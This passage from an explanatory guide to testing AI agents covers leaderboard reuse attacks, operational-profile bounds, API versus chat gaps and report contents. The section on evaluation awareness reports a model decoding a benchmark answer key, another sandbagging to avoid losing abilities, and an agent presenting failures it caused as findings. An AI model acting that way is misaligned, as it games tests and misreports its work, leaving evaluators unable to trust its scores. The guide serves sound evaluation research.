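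### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own defence, the Ladder, is simpler. The organiser chooses a margin and publishes a new score only if it beats the published best by more than that margin. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best. The organiser also rounds published scores to a multiple of the margin.

Suppose the margin is one point and four versions of the refund agent score 93.2%, 93.9%, 92.5% and 94.6% on the hidden requests. The owner reports 93%, 93%, 93% and 95%. The developer can't tell that the second version did slightly better than the first and the third slightly worse, and therefore gains nothing by chasing such small differences.

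The coin-flip attack now yields very little information. In a series of 1,000 random lists, only about seven would set a new record, and fewer still would do so by the required margin. The majority vote therefore has only a few lists to combine. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the published best score is at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n, whatever strategy the participant uses.

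They also give a version that needs no fixed margin. It compares the new submission with the previous best question by question, and publishes the score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real competition on judging photographs, the ranking hardly changed.

The protection weakens if a participant can open several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) also describes an attack that substantially biases the original Ladder. Adding noise to the comparisons and the published scores defeats that attack and improves the guarantee.

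The Ladder can help a developer choose between versions, but it can't show that the latest one has got worse, which is a more basic limitation for re-testing. It tracks the best version so far, so if an update lowered the refund agent's score from 95% to 80%, the owner would still report 95%.

### What happened in ordinary competitions

In practice, reuse has done much less damage than the coin-flip attack suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, covers 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle normally splits the test data at random into a public part and a private part. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores decide the final ranking. If participants have overfitted to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

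Of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, 29 had an average gap of no more than about two points in either direction. The other five had obvious problems. One had a split that wasn't properly random, one had data from only seven people, and three had very small test sets. In the most popular competitions, one of which received more than 35,000 submissions, the gap was only about one point even among the top 10% of submissions. The gaps were often larger than chance alone would predict, so there was probably some mild overfitting.

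Individual participants can still hurt their own final results by tuning to the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle-physics competition in which the team leading the public ranking fell to eighth in the final one. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

These results are less reassuring for small tests. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, many more than the shop is likely to have. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

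Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for the good results. If developers use the test set only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

### Why feedback on many criteria is riskier

In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) argue that this explanation may fail when a benchmark measures several things. Few submissions set a record when there is only one score, but with several criteria, a submission with a poor average can still be the best for users who care most about one of them.

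Suppose one version of the refund agent gets 10% of simple requests and 90% of disputes wrong, a second gets 40% of each wrong, and a third gets 90% of simple requests and 10% of disputes wrong. The first is best for a shop with almost no disputes, the second for a shop with equal numbers of each, and the third for a shop with mostly disputes. Each version sets a record under some weighting of simple requests and disputes, so the evaluator has a reason to publish a new result for each.

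Allouah and Duchi use this to show how the hidden data can leak. A developer prepares a sequence of submissions, each of which will be the best by a clear margin under its own weighting, and shifts each one's error rates slightly, by an amount that depends on an unknown property of the data. Because every submission sets a record, an accurate leaderboard has to report its score, which reveals that property. The developer can then use what they learned to design the next submission.

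With one criterion, such a sequence soon ends, because each record must beat the last by the margin and the error rate can't fall below zero. With d criteria, its possible length grows exponentially with d, so all k submissions can be records with only on the order of log k criteria.

For a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once there are on the order of log k criteria, the worst-case test size grows in proportion to √k. If submissions rise from a thousand to a million, log k doubles, but √k grows about 32 times. The √k result holds even if the evaluator announces only which model is best. Reaching √k growth takes many more criteria if users can compare models on only one criterion at a time and not on mixtures of criteria.

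#### Attacks on four benchmarks

To see whether this matters on real data, Allouah and Duchi adapted the coin-flip attack to four benchmarks for language models, each with five to ten criteria. They chose two existing models that tended to fail on different questions and built thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one of the two models at random. They submitted the routers, kept those that looked better than the midpoint between the two models or set new records, and combined them by majority vote.

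They compared two kinds of feedback. Under single-score feedback, the attacker sees the overall average only when it sets a new record. Under multi-criteria feedback, the attacker sees a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. The table gives the results of 250 trials per benchmark. The gap is the largest difference in a trial between the published best score and the corresponding score on fresh questions. The table shows the gap that one trial in ten exceeded. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on the fresh ones.

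| Benchmark | Gap, single score | Gap, many criteria | False winners, single score | False winners, many criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61.2% | 100% |

No final router ranked first on the fresh questions in any trial. Requiring a margin helped. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin cut the rate of false winners to 8.4% under single-score feedback, but only to 66.8% under multi-criteria feedback. Larger margins reduce the rate further but can also hide real improvements.

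These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Nobody has yet repeated Roelofs and colleagues' Kaggle study on multi-criteria benchmarks. The Kaggle competitions each used a single score, so an evaluator can't assume the results also apply to a test with ten scores.

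### Publishing only the best variant

A developer can also benefit from luck, without adapting anything, by testing several variants and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found evidence that developers could do this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. The companies didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

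Singh and colleagues couldn't see those private scores, so they don't know how much any company gained. Instead, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

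LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlap. It also said that any company may submit as many variants as it likes if there is capacity.

The reply about noise is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores is exploiting that noise. With intervals of about 21 points either way, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score a little over 20 points too high on average. Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is genuine. Scoring the chosen variant only on new votes would separate the genuine gain from the noise.

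Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score and limiting how many private variants each company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in September 2025, limits the ranking to generally available models. That rule alone doesn't stop a company from using private scores to decide which variant to release.

### Rules for the shop

The safest feedback on a hidden set is only whether a version passed or failed. Suppose the owner allows three attempts on the same hidden requests and says only "failed" after each unsuccessful one. When the developer prepares the third version, all they have learned about the hidden set is that the first two versions failed on it. The calculation can therefore treat all three versions as if the developer had chosen them in advance. This lets the owner divide the 10% false-pass risk among the three attempts,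 as with fresh requests, and use the same 67 requests for all of them.

Reporting the exact number of failures requires many more trials, because the developer could prepare a different second version for every possible score and a different third version for every pair of scores. To keep the risk at 10% in the worst case, the owner would have to allow for nearly 70,000 possible versions, and each attempt would need 263 clean trials.

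A developer who learns only that a system failed can't repair much, so the owner of the hidden set should provide a separate development set with full details of every mistake. The development set can include results for each type of request, because nobody will use it for the verdict. If the owner also wants overall scores from the hidden set, they should fix the weights for different types of request before the first test.

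The owner should retire a hidden set after the planned number of reports, or as soon as the developer sees any of its requests or individual results. Revealing one failed request also reveals that the agent got the others right, so replacing only that request isn't enough. Retired requests can go into the development or regression set.

Comparing scores on old and fresh requests is a useful check, but it isn't sensitive enough to replace a schedule. With 200 requests in each set and a pass rate near 95%, a gap of up to about four points could easily be due to chance.

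To allow for re-tests, it is best to write all the requests in advance, shuffle them and divide them into blocks with a similar mix of request types. The owner should open a new block only after the agent has failed on the previous one. Under the earlier rule that halves the remaining risk at each attempt, the first three blocks need 217 requests in total, 59 of them in the first. If the agent passes on the first block, the other 158 are still available for testing later updates.

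*How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) recommends that the final private test include kinds of scenario that the public test leaves out, so that competitors can't practise on them. For example, the shop could leave late returns of gift-card orders out of the development set and include them in every hidden block. If a supplier has tried many versions, the owner should ask for the number and run only the chosen version on an unopened block.

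Unopened blocks can still go out of date. If the shop changes its return period again, the owner has to update the answers and the mix of purchase dates in each block before opening it.

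## Interpreting and reporting a result

If the repaired refund agent passes on its second block of unopened requests, the owner can claim, at the test's confidence level, that this version correctly handles at least 95% of requests like those in the test when it uses the same tools. The claim doesn't cover later versions, other databases or untested kinds of request.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, call this a bounded claim and propose a standard form of it for banks. The bank states how much the agent does without a person's approval, what work it is for, which actions it may take and which controls limit it. A test can disprove any part of the claim. For example, a bank may claim that a person approves every important action. If the logs show that the approvers accept everything without looking, Hsu and colleagues would put the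 agent in a more autonomous class, regardless of its settings. They also suggest sending approvers harmless but incorrect proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, and counting how many they catch. The shop owner could use the same method to measure how many of the agent's mistakes a clerk would notice.

### When the mix of requests changes

The operational profile is the mix of cases that a system meets in use. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each type of request, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the agent's pass rates on them, its overall pass rate is

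p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + …

The overall rate can therefore fall even if the agent does as well as before on every type.

Suppose the owner uses the 306-trial plan, which allows ten failures. The agent gets 294 of 300 ordinary requests right (98%) and three of six disputes involving several items (50%). It passes with 297 successes (97%). After Christmas, disputes rise from 2% of requests to 10%. If the agent's success rate on each type of request stays the same, its overall rate falls to 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50% = 93.2%, below the 95% threshold. The overall rate is below the threshold if disputes make up more than about one request in 16.

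The owner can't predict this precisely, because three successes in six are compatible with a true pass rate on disputes anywhere from 19% to 81%. At 81%, the agent would still get 96% of the January requests right.

The same effect appears in figures on real agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's coding agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A team that divided its tasks equally among the three types would see a success rate of 46%. If four fifths of its tasks were monitoring and the rest were split equally between the other two types, the rate would be 69%.

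#### A bound for a different mix

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how much the result of a failure-free test can weaken when the mix of cases in real use differs from the mix in the test. Their main example is nuclear reactor shutdown software, which has to respond to several classes of incident. The usual zero-failure formula assumes that each class makes up the same share of the test as of real use.

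Let nᵢ be the number of clean trials of class i, pᵢ its share of real use and α the accepted risk of a false pass. The failure rate in use is then at most about

max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

The worst case depends only on the class with the largest ratio of use to test coverage, because all the system's failures could be in that class.

In their numerical example, a system passes 3,000 trials without a failure, but only six of those trials, or 0.2%, come from one of the five classes. If real use has the same mix, the failure rate is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. If that class grows to 10.2% of real use, the limit rises to 4.0%, about 40 times as high. Six clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 39% on that class, and 10.2% of 39% is 4.0%. (The formula above is slightly too cautious here and gives 5.1%.)

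A small number of extra trials of rare classes can remedy this. With 300 more clean trials of the rare class, the limit in the example rises only to 0.22%. With 300 more of every class, it stays at 0.1% even if any one class's share grows by ten percentage points. Another option is to set a minimum number of trials for each class. For 50 very rare classes and a minimum of five trials each, this takes at most 250 extra trials, compared with the 4,600 needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

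For the shop, suppose the 45-trial test contained one dispute and the agent got everything right. If disputes then rise to 10% of requests, the test supports a pass rate of about 90.6% instead of 95%. With four more disputes in the test, all handled correctly, it would still have supported 95%. The extra disputes would also have made it much harder for a weak agent to pass, because an agent that gets half of all disputes right has only a 3% chance of getting all five right.

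The owner may know only that no type will exceed 30% of future requests. In that case, 14 trials of each type without a failure are enough to support a 95% success rate at 90% confidence (0.3/0.05 × 2.303 = 13.8). This assumes that the requests within each type stay as hard as they were in the test.

### Do scores carry over to real use?

Developers offer many models both through an application programming interface (API), which lets software connect to the model directly, and through a chat website or app, which most people use. Evaluators usually test through the API because it is easier to automate. The chat product adds hidden instructions and may add filters and tools, so the model can behave differently there.

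Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the API and the chatbot interface for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent identical questions from nine benchmarks through both within seconds, and repeated every question five times. Each run started in a new browser session with memory and personalisation turned off. They turned off tools such as web search or, for Gemini, told the model not to use them.

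Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat interface. Every system had a higher average through the API, with gaps ranging from 1.9 points for one version of Gemini to 4.6 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking, which had a 19-point gap on one benchmark. Some systems did better through the chat interface on particular benchmarks.

Repeat runs also agreed less often through the chat interface than through the API. Wang and colleagues measured the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. This chance was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the chat interface, so disagreement was about two thirds more common through the chat interface (5.2% compared with 3.1%). For GPT 5.4 Thinking, agreement fell from 96.5% to 90.9%, while for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell only from 98.4% to 97.8%.

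The systems' ranking also changed. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on one where all scores were between about 92% and 96%. Large differences in score therefore carried over much better than small ones. On a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but scored slightly lower in the chat interface.

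Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat results through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions brought the agreement between runs close to the chat level, but hardly changed the gap in accuracy. Changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy. They couldn't confirm that the chat product and the API used exactly the same model, so some of the gap may come from a difference between models. The gap matters more than its cause to someone deciding whether to rely on the chat product. If the shop's customers write to the refund agent through a chat window, the owner should send the test requests through that window too.

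#### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own employees do. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results against the requirements it sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average.

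In November, Epoch tested newer models, and Hong (2026) gives the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the work tasks Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. An employer who chose between them by the index would not have known about this difference. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

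No model met the standard on any task, partly because Epoch removes tasks that models can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The results are good evidence about the work that remains, but they understate how much of Epoch's work a model can do. They also come from a few tasks at one organisation, so the 17-point difference between Fable and Astra may not hold elsewhere.

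### When the system recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it is being tested. Developers now discuss evaluation awareness in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model sometimes told testers it thought they were testing it. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports increased signs that the model knew it was in an evaluation, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

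Evaluation awareness can make a score too high. If the refund agent suspects a test, it might check dates more carefully or look for the answers. Anthropic described two cases in 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, working on a web-search benchmark, guessed that it was being tested, worked out which test it was, and decoded the answer key.

It can also make a score too low. In 2024, Apollo Research let Claude 3.5 Sonnet find a document saying that a high score in arithmetic would lead the developers to remove some of its abilities. In some runs, the model then gave wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A refund agent has no obvious reason to sandbag, but it might take less care over a payment if it concludes that no real money is involved.

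Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested. This gives only a minimum for how often the model recognises a test, since it can do so without writing it down. Dropping the trials with such mentions doesn't solve the problem, and it could skew the results if the requests that prompt them are unusually easy or hard.

A better method is to make the test look like ordinary use. Invented names, round prices or an improbable number of purchases made exactly 14 days ago might reveal that the owner's requests are a test. The owner can mix the requests near the limit with ordinary ones and copy the style of real messages. A separate language model can then try to tell the test requests from real ones. If it does no better than guessing, the test requests at least contain no obvious signs that they are tests.

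To measure how much recognising a test changes the agent's score, the owner can write each request in two versions, one with signs that it is a test and one without, and run both. If the agent gets 98% of the first kind right and 94% of the second, recognising the test may have added four percentage points. But the versions without those signs may be harder to read, so someone should check that a clerk finds both equally clear.

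The owner can also run the agent on live requests for a week while clerks make the actual decisions. Real requests contain no signs of a test, though the agent could notice that its payments never go through. This method covers only the requests that happen to arrive, so it can't replace a test with many difficult cases.

### Reading a failure

A failed test shows that the agent isn't good enough under those conditions, but the owner also needs to know why. After ruling out a faulty test, the owner can get some indication of the cause from the pattern of successes and failures.

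| What happens when the owner reruns the request | Likely cause | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| It fails every time, under old and new conditions | Missing capability | Use a stronger model or send these requests to a clerk |
| It fails in some runs and succeeds in others | Inconsistency | Add a check before payment, or simplify the process |
| It succeeds until one condition changes | Sensitivity to that change | Repair the instruction, tool or notes involved |
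| It succeeds with more time, better instructions or a missing tool | Poor elicitation | Adopt the new set-up and test it on fresh requests |

Elicitation means drawing out what a system can do, so poor elicitation is a test set-up that prevents the system from showing an ability it has.

A few failures are not enough to show that an ability is missing. If the agent fails a request in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. After 30 failures in a row, it could still be as high as 10%. A single success isn't conclusive either if the agent only had to choose between paying and declining, because it could have guessed correctly. The owner should check whether the agent looked up the right order and applied the right rule.

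To check whether the system is sensitive to one particular change, the owner can rerun a failed request several times, restoring a different original condition each time: the old field names, the old policy (and the answer it requires), or the simpler wording. If only one of these reruns succeeds, that suggests the system is sensitive to the condition restored in that rerun.

Poor elicitation is easy to mistake for missing capability. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' capabilities. Human evaluators can make the same mistake, so it helps to check whether failed runs ended because they reached a limit on time, length or cost.

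Refusals can also make a result confusing. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked some of the questions. The model ranked highest on the questions it answered itself, and at or near the top when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked ones. Its ranking dropped significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures. The ranking on questions the model answered itself is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what it can do. The shop owner should count an unjustified refusal as a failure, because the customer doesn't get a decision.

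A visible defect doesn't always reveal its cause. In late 2025, Scale AI sorted agents' failed attempts at freelance projects. The best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects successfully. In 45.6% of the failures, the work was below professional standard, and 35.7% included incomplete or damaged deliverables, such as a video that stopped early. The agent may have lacked the ability to finish the video, or it may have run out of time. Rerunning the project with a longer time limit would help distinguish between these causes.

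The purpose of a test determines how much effort evaluators should put into elicitation. To find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, evaluators should try many set-ups, since a determined user would do the same. The shop owner only needs to know how well the agent does with the set-up the shop will use.

### What a report has to contain

A test report should identify the exact system tested. Hsu and colleagues require it to list the model and its version, the software around it, its tools and access rights, the environment where it runs, the person responsible for it, and the date. The report should also include settings such as temperature and reasoning effort.

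OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that Astra ran at a reasoning setting called "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model took over. Suppose Fable had averaged 60% on the 113 tasks. Counting the other nine as complete failures would lower its score to 55.6%, and counting them as complete successes would raise it to 63.0%. An exclusion of this size can therefore change a score by almost as much as the reported lead, and readers can work this out only if the report gives both totals.

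The evaluator should explain who wrote the scenarios, how they checked the answers, what mix of cases they used and whether they selected any because a model had failed on them. Hsu and colleagues also want the evaluator to state how closely the test matched actual use, including the tools, data, access rights and response times. For the shop, that would include whether the requests went through the chat window.

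Evaluators need to set and date the pass threshold, the number of trials and the stopping rule before the first trial. If the rule allows an inconclusive verdict, the report should describe what happens after one. The report must also list every attempt, including failed ones and those on versions the developer abandoned, because each retake is another chance to pass by luck.

When a test was not run, a short note explaining why can keep readers from mistaking the missing score for a bad one. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because a data-retention rule would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

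Every pass rate needs a confidence interval that accounts for the correlation between results on different versions of the same request. If an agent is tested on 30 requests, each worded four ways, and gets 114 of the 120 right, an intraclass correlation of 0.6 widens the 95% interval from about 90%–98% to about 84%–99%.

A report should give results separately for each type of request and for each type and severity of change. A reader whose customers send more disputes than the test included can then recalculate the overall pass rate for their own mix of requests. The report should also give the number of trials behind each figure, since "100% of disputes" could mean two out of two.

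A report should also make clear where each statement comes from. Hsu and colleagues distinguish facts that someone has measured, read from the system's settings, taken from a document or simply asserted, and they mark missing information as missing. If a policy document gives an agent read-only access but the agent's password also lets it change records, both facts go into the report as a conflict. Hsu and colleagues also distinguish between claims that an institution has only asserted, claims it has tested itself, and claims an independent assessor has tested.

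Finally, the report needs an expiry date and a list of events that would make it invalid sooner. Hsu and colleagues include using the agent for a new kind of work, letting it take more consequential actions, removing an important control, and changing the model or the surrounding software in a way that could alter the tested behaviour. The shop could add a change in its mix of requests, such as disputes rising above 5%.

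### One combined score or several minimums

An evaluator can combine the results into one composite score, set a separate minimum for each, or do both. This choice can affect which agent the shop buys. Suppose one agent correctly handles 98% of ordinary requests and 50% of disputes, while another correctly handles 96% and 90%. If disputes make up 2% of requests, the first agent has the higher overall pass rate, 97.0% compared with 95.9%. But if a wrong ordinary decision costs $50 and a wrong dispute decision costs $200, the first agent's mistakes cost $2,980 per thousand requests and the second's cost $2,360.

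A composite score based on costs can account for such trade-offs. It also lets a buyer rank many agents, and because it uses all the trials, it is less affected by chance than a score for one small category. But the result depends on the weights, so a buyer with a different mix of requests or different costs may need the opposite ranking. Some harms are also hard to price.

Separate minimums, which Hsu and colleagues call floors, prevent a good average from hiding a serious weakness. Under their scheme, an agent that misses a safety floor can't receive a reliability profile, however well it does overall. They also keep the other measures separate. A shop might set a floor for protecting customers' details, since no number of correct refunds would make up for sending one customer's details to another.

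Each additional floor makes it more likely that a good agent will fail by chance, and each needs enough trials of its own. Showing with 90% confidence that an agent gets at least 90% of disputes right takes 22 trials without an error, even though disputes may be a tiny part of the business. An evaluator who sets many floors and runs only a few trials for each will either reject many good agents or have to set the floors so low that they exclude hardly any.

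The same choice arises within a single task. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the individual requirements but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, because an all-or-nothing score stays near zero until a model is almost good enough. But in Epoch's October test, every piece of work would have gone back for revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it, even when it met most of the requirements.

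For the refund agent, it makes sense to set floors for the few failures the shop can't accept, then use expected cost to choose among the agents that meet those floors. If the report also gives each result separately, another shop can apply its own weights.

### A model report for the refund agent

The owner requires the agent to meet a threshold of 95% for the ordinary mix of requests and 90% for requests made close to the 14-day limit. Intervals are at the 95% level.

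| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the new database and the 14-day policy, the agent gets at least 95% of refund requests right, and at least 90% of those made 12 to 17 days after purchase. Disputes over several items are outside the claim and go to a clerk. |
| System | Agent version 3.2, with the model version of November 10. Temperature 0.7, no notes from earlier cases, payments up to $200. |
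| Test conditions | Website chat window and a copy of the live database, reset before every trial. Payments were simulated. |
| Requests | Two clerks wrote new requests for each attempt and worked out the answers separately. The main set follows November's mix, without disputes. |
| Rule, dated November 20 | No failures in either set. First attempt: 59 main requests and 29 near the limit. Second: 72 and 36. Third and last: 86 and 42. The false-pass risk over all attempts is below 10% for each threshold. |
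| First attempt, November 24 | Version 3.1 failed, with 57 of 59 and 25 of 29 correct. It counted working days instead of calendar days. The developer corrected the instructions. |
| Second attempt, December 1 | Version 3.2 passed, with 72 of 72 and 36 of 36 correct. |
| Baseline | Old database and 30-day policy: 99 of 100 correct (95% to 100%). |
| Light change | New conditions, with 30 requests in four wordings each: 114 of 120 correct (84% to 99%, by family). |
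| Heavy change | New conditions, with frequent database timeouts: 31 of 40 correct (62% to 88%). The agent passed the other nine to a clerk and made no wrong payments. |
| Disputes, for information | 11 of 22 correct (31% to 69%). |
| Signs of test awareness | The agent's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in one of the 108 trials of the second attempt. |
| Valid until | March 1, or until the shop changes the model, instructions, tools, database, policy or payment limit, or requests near the limit exceed 10% of the total. |
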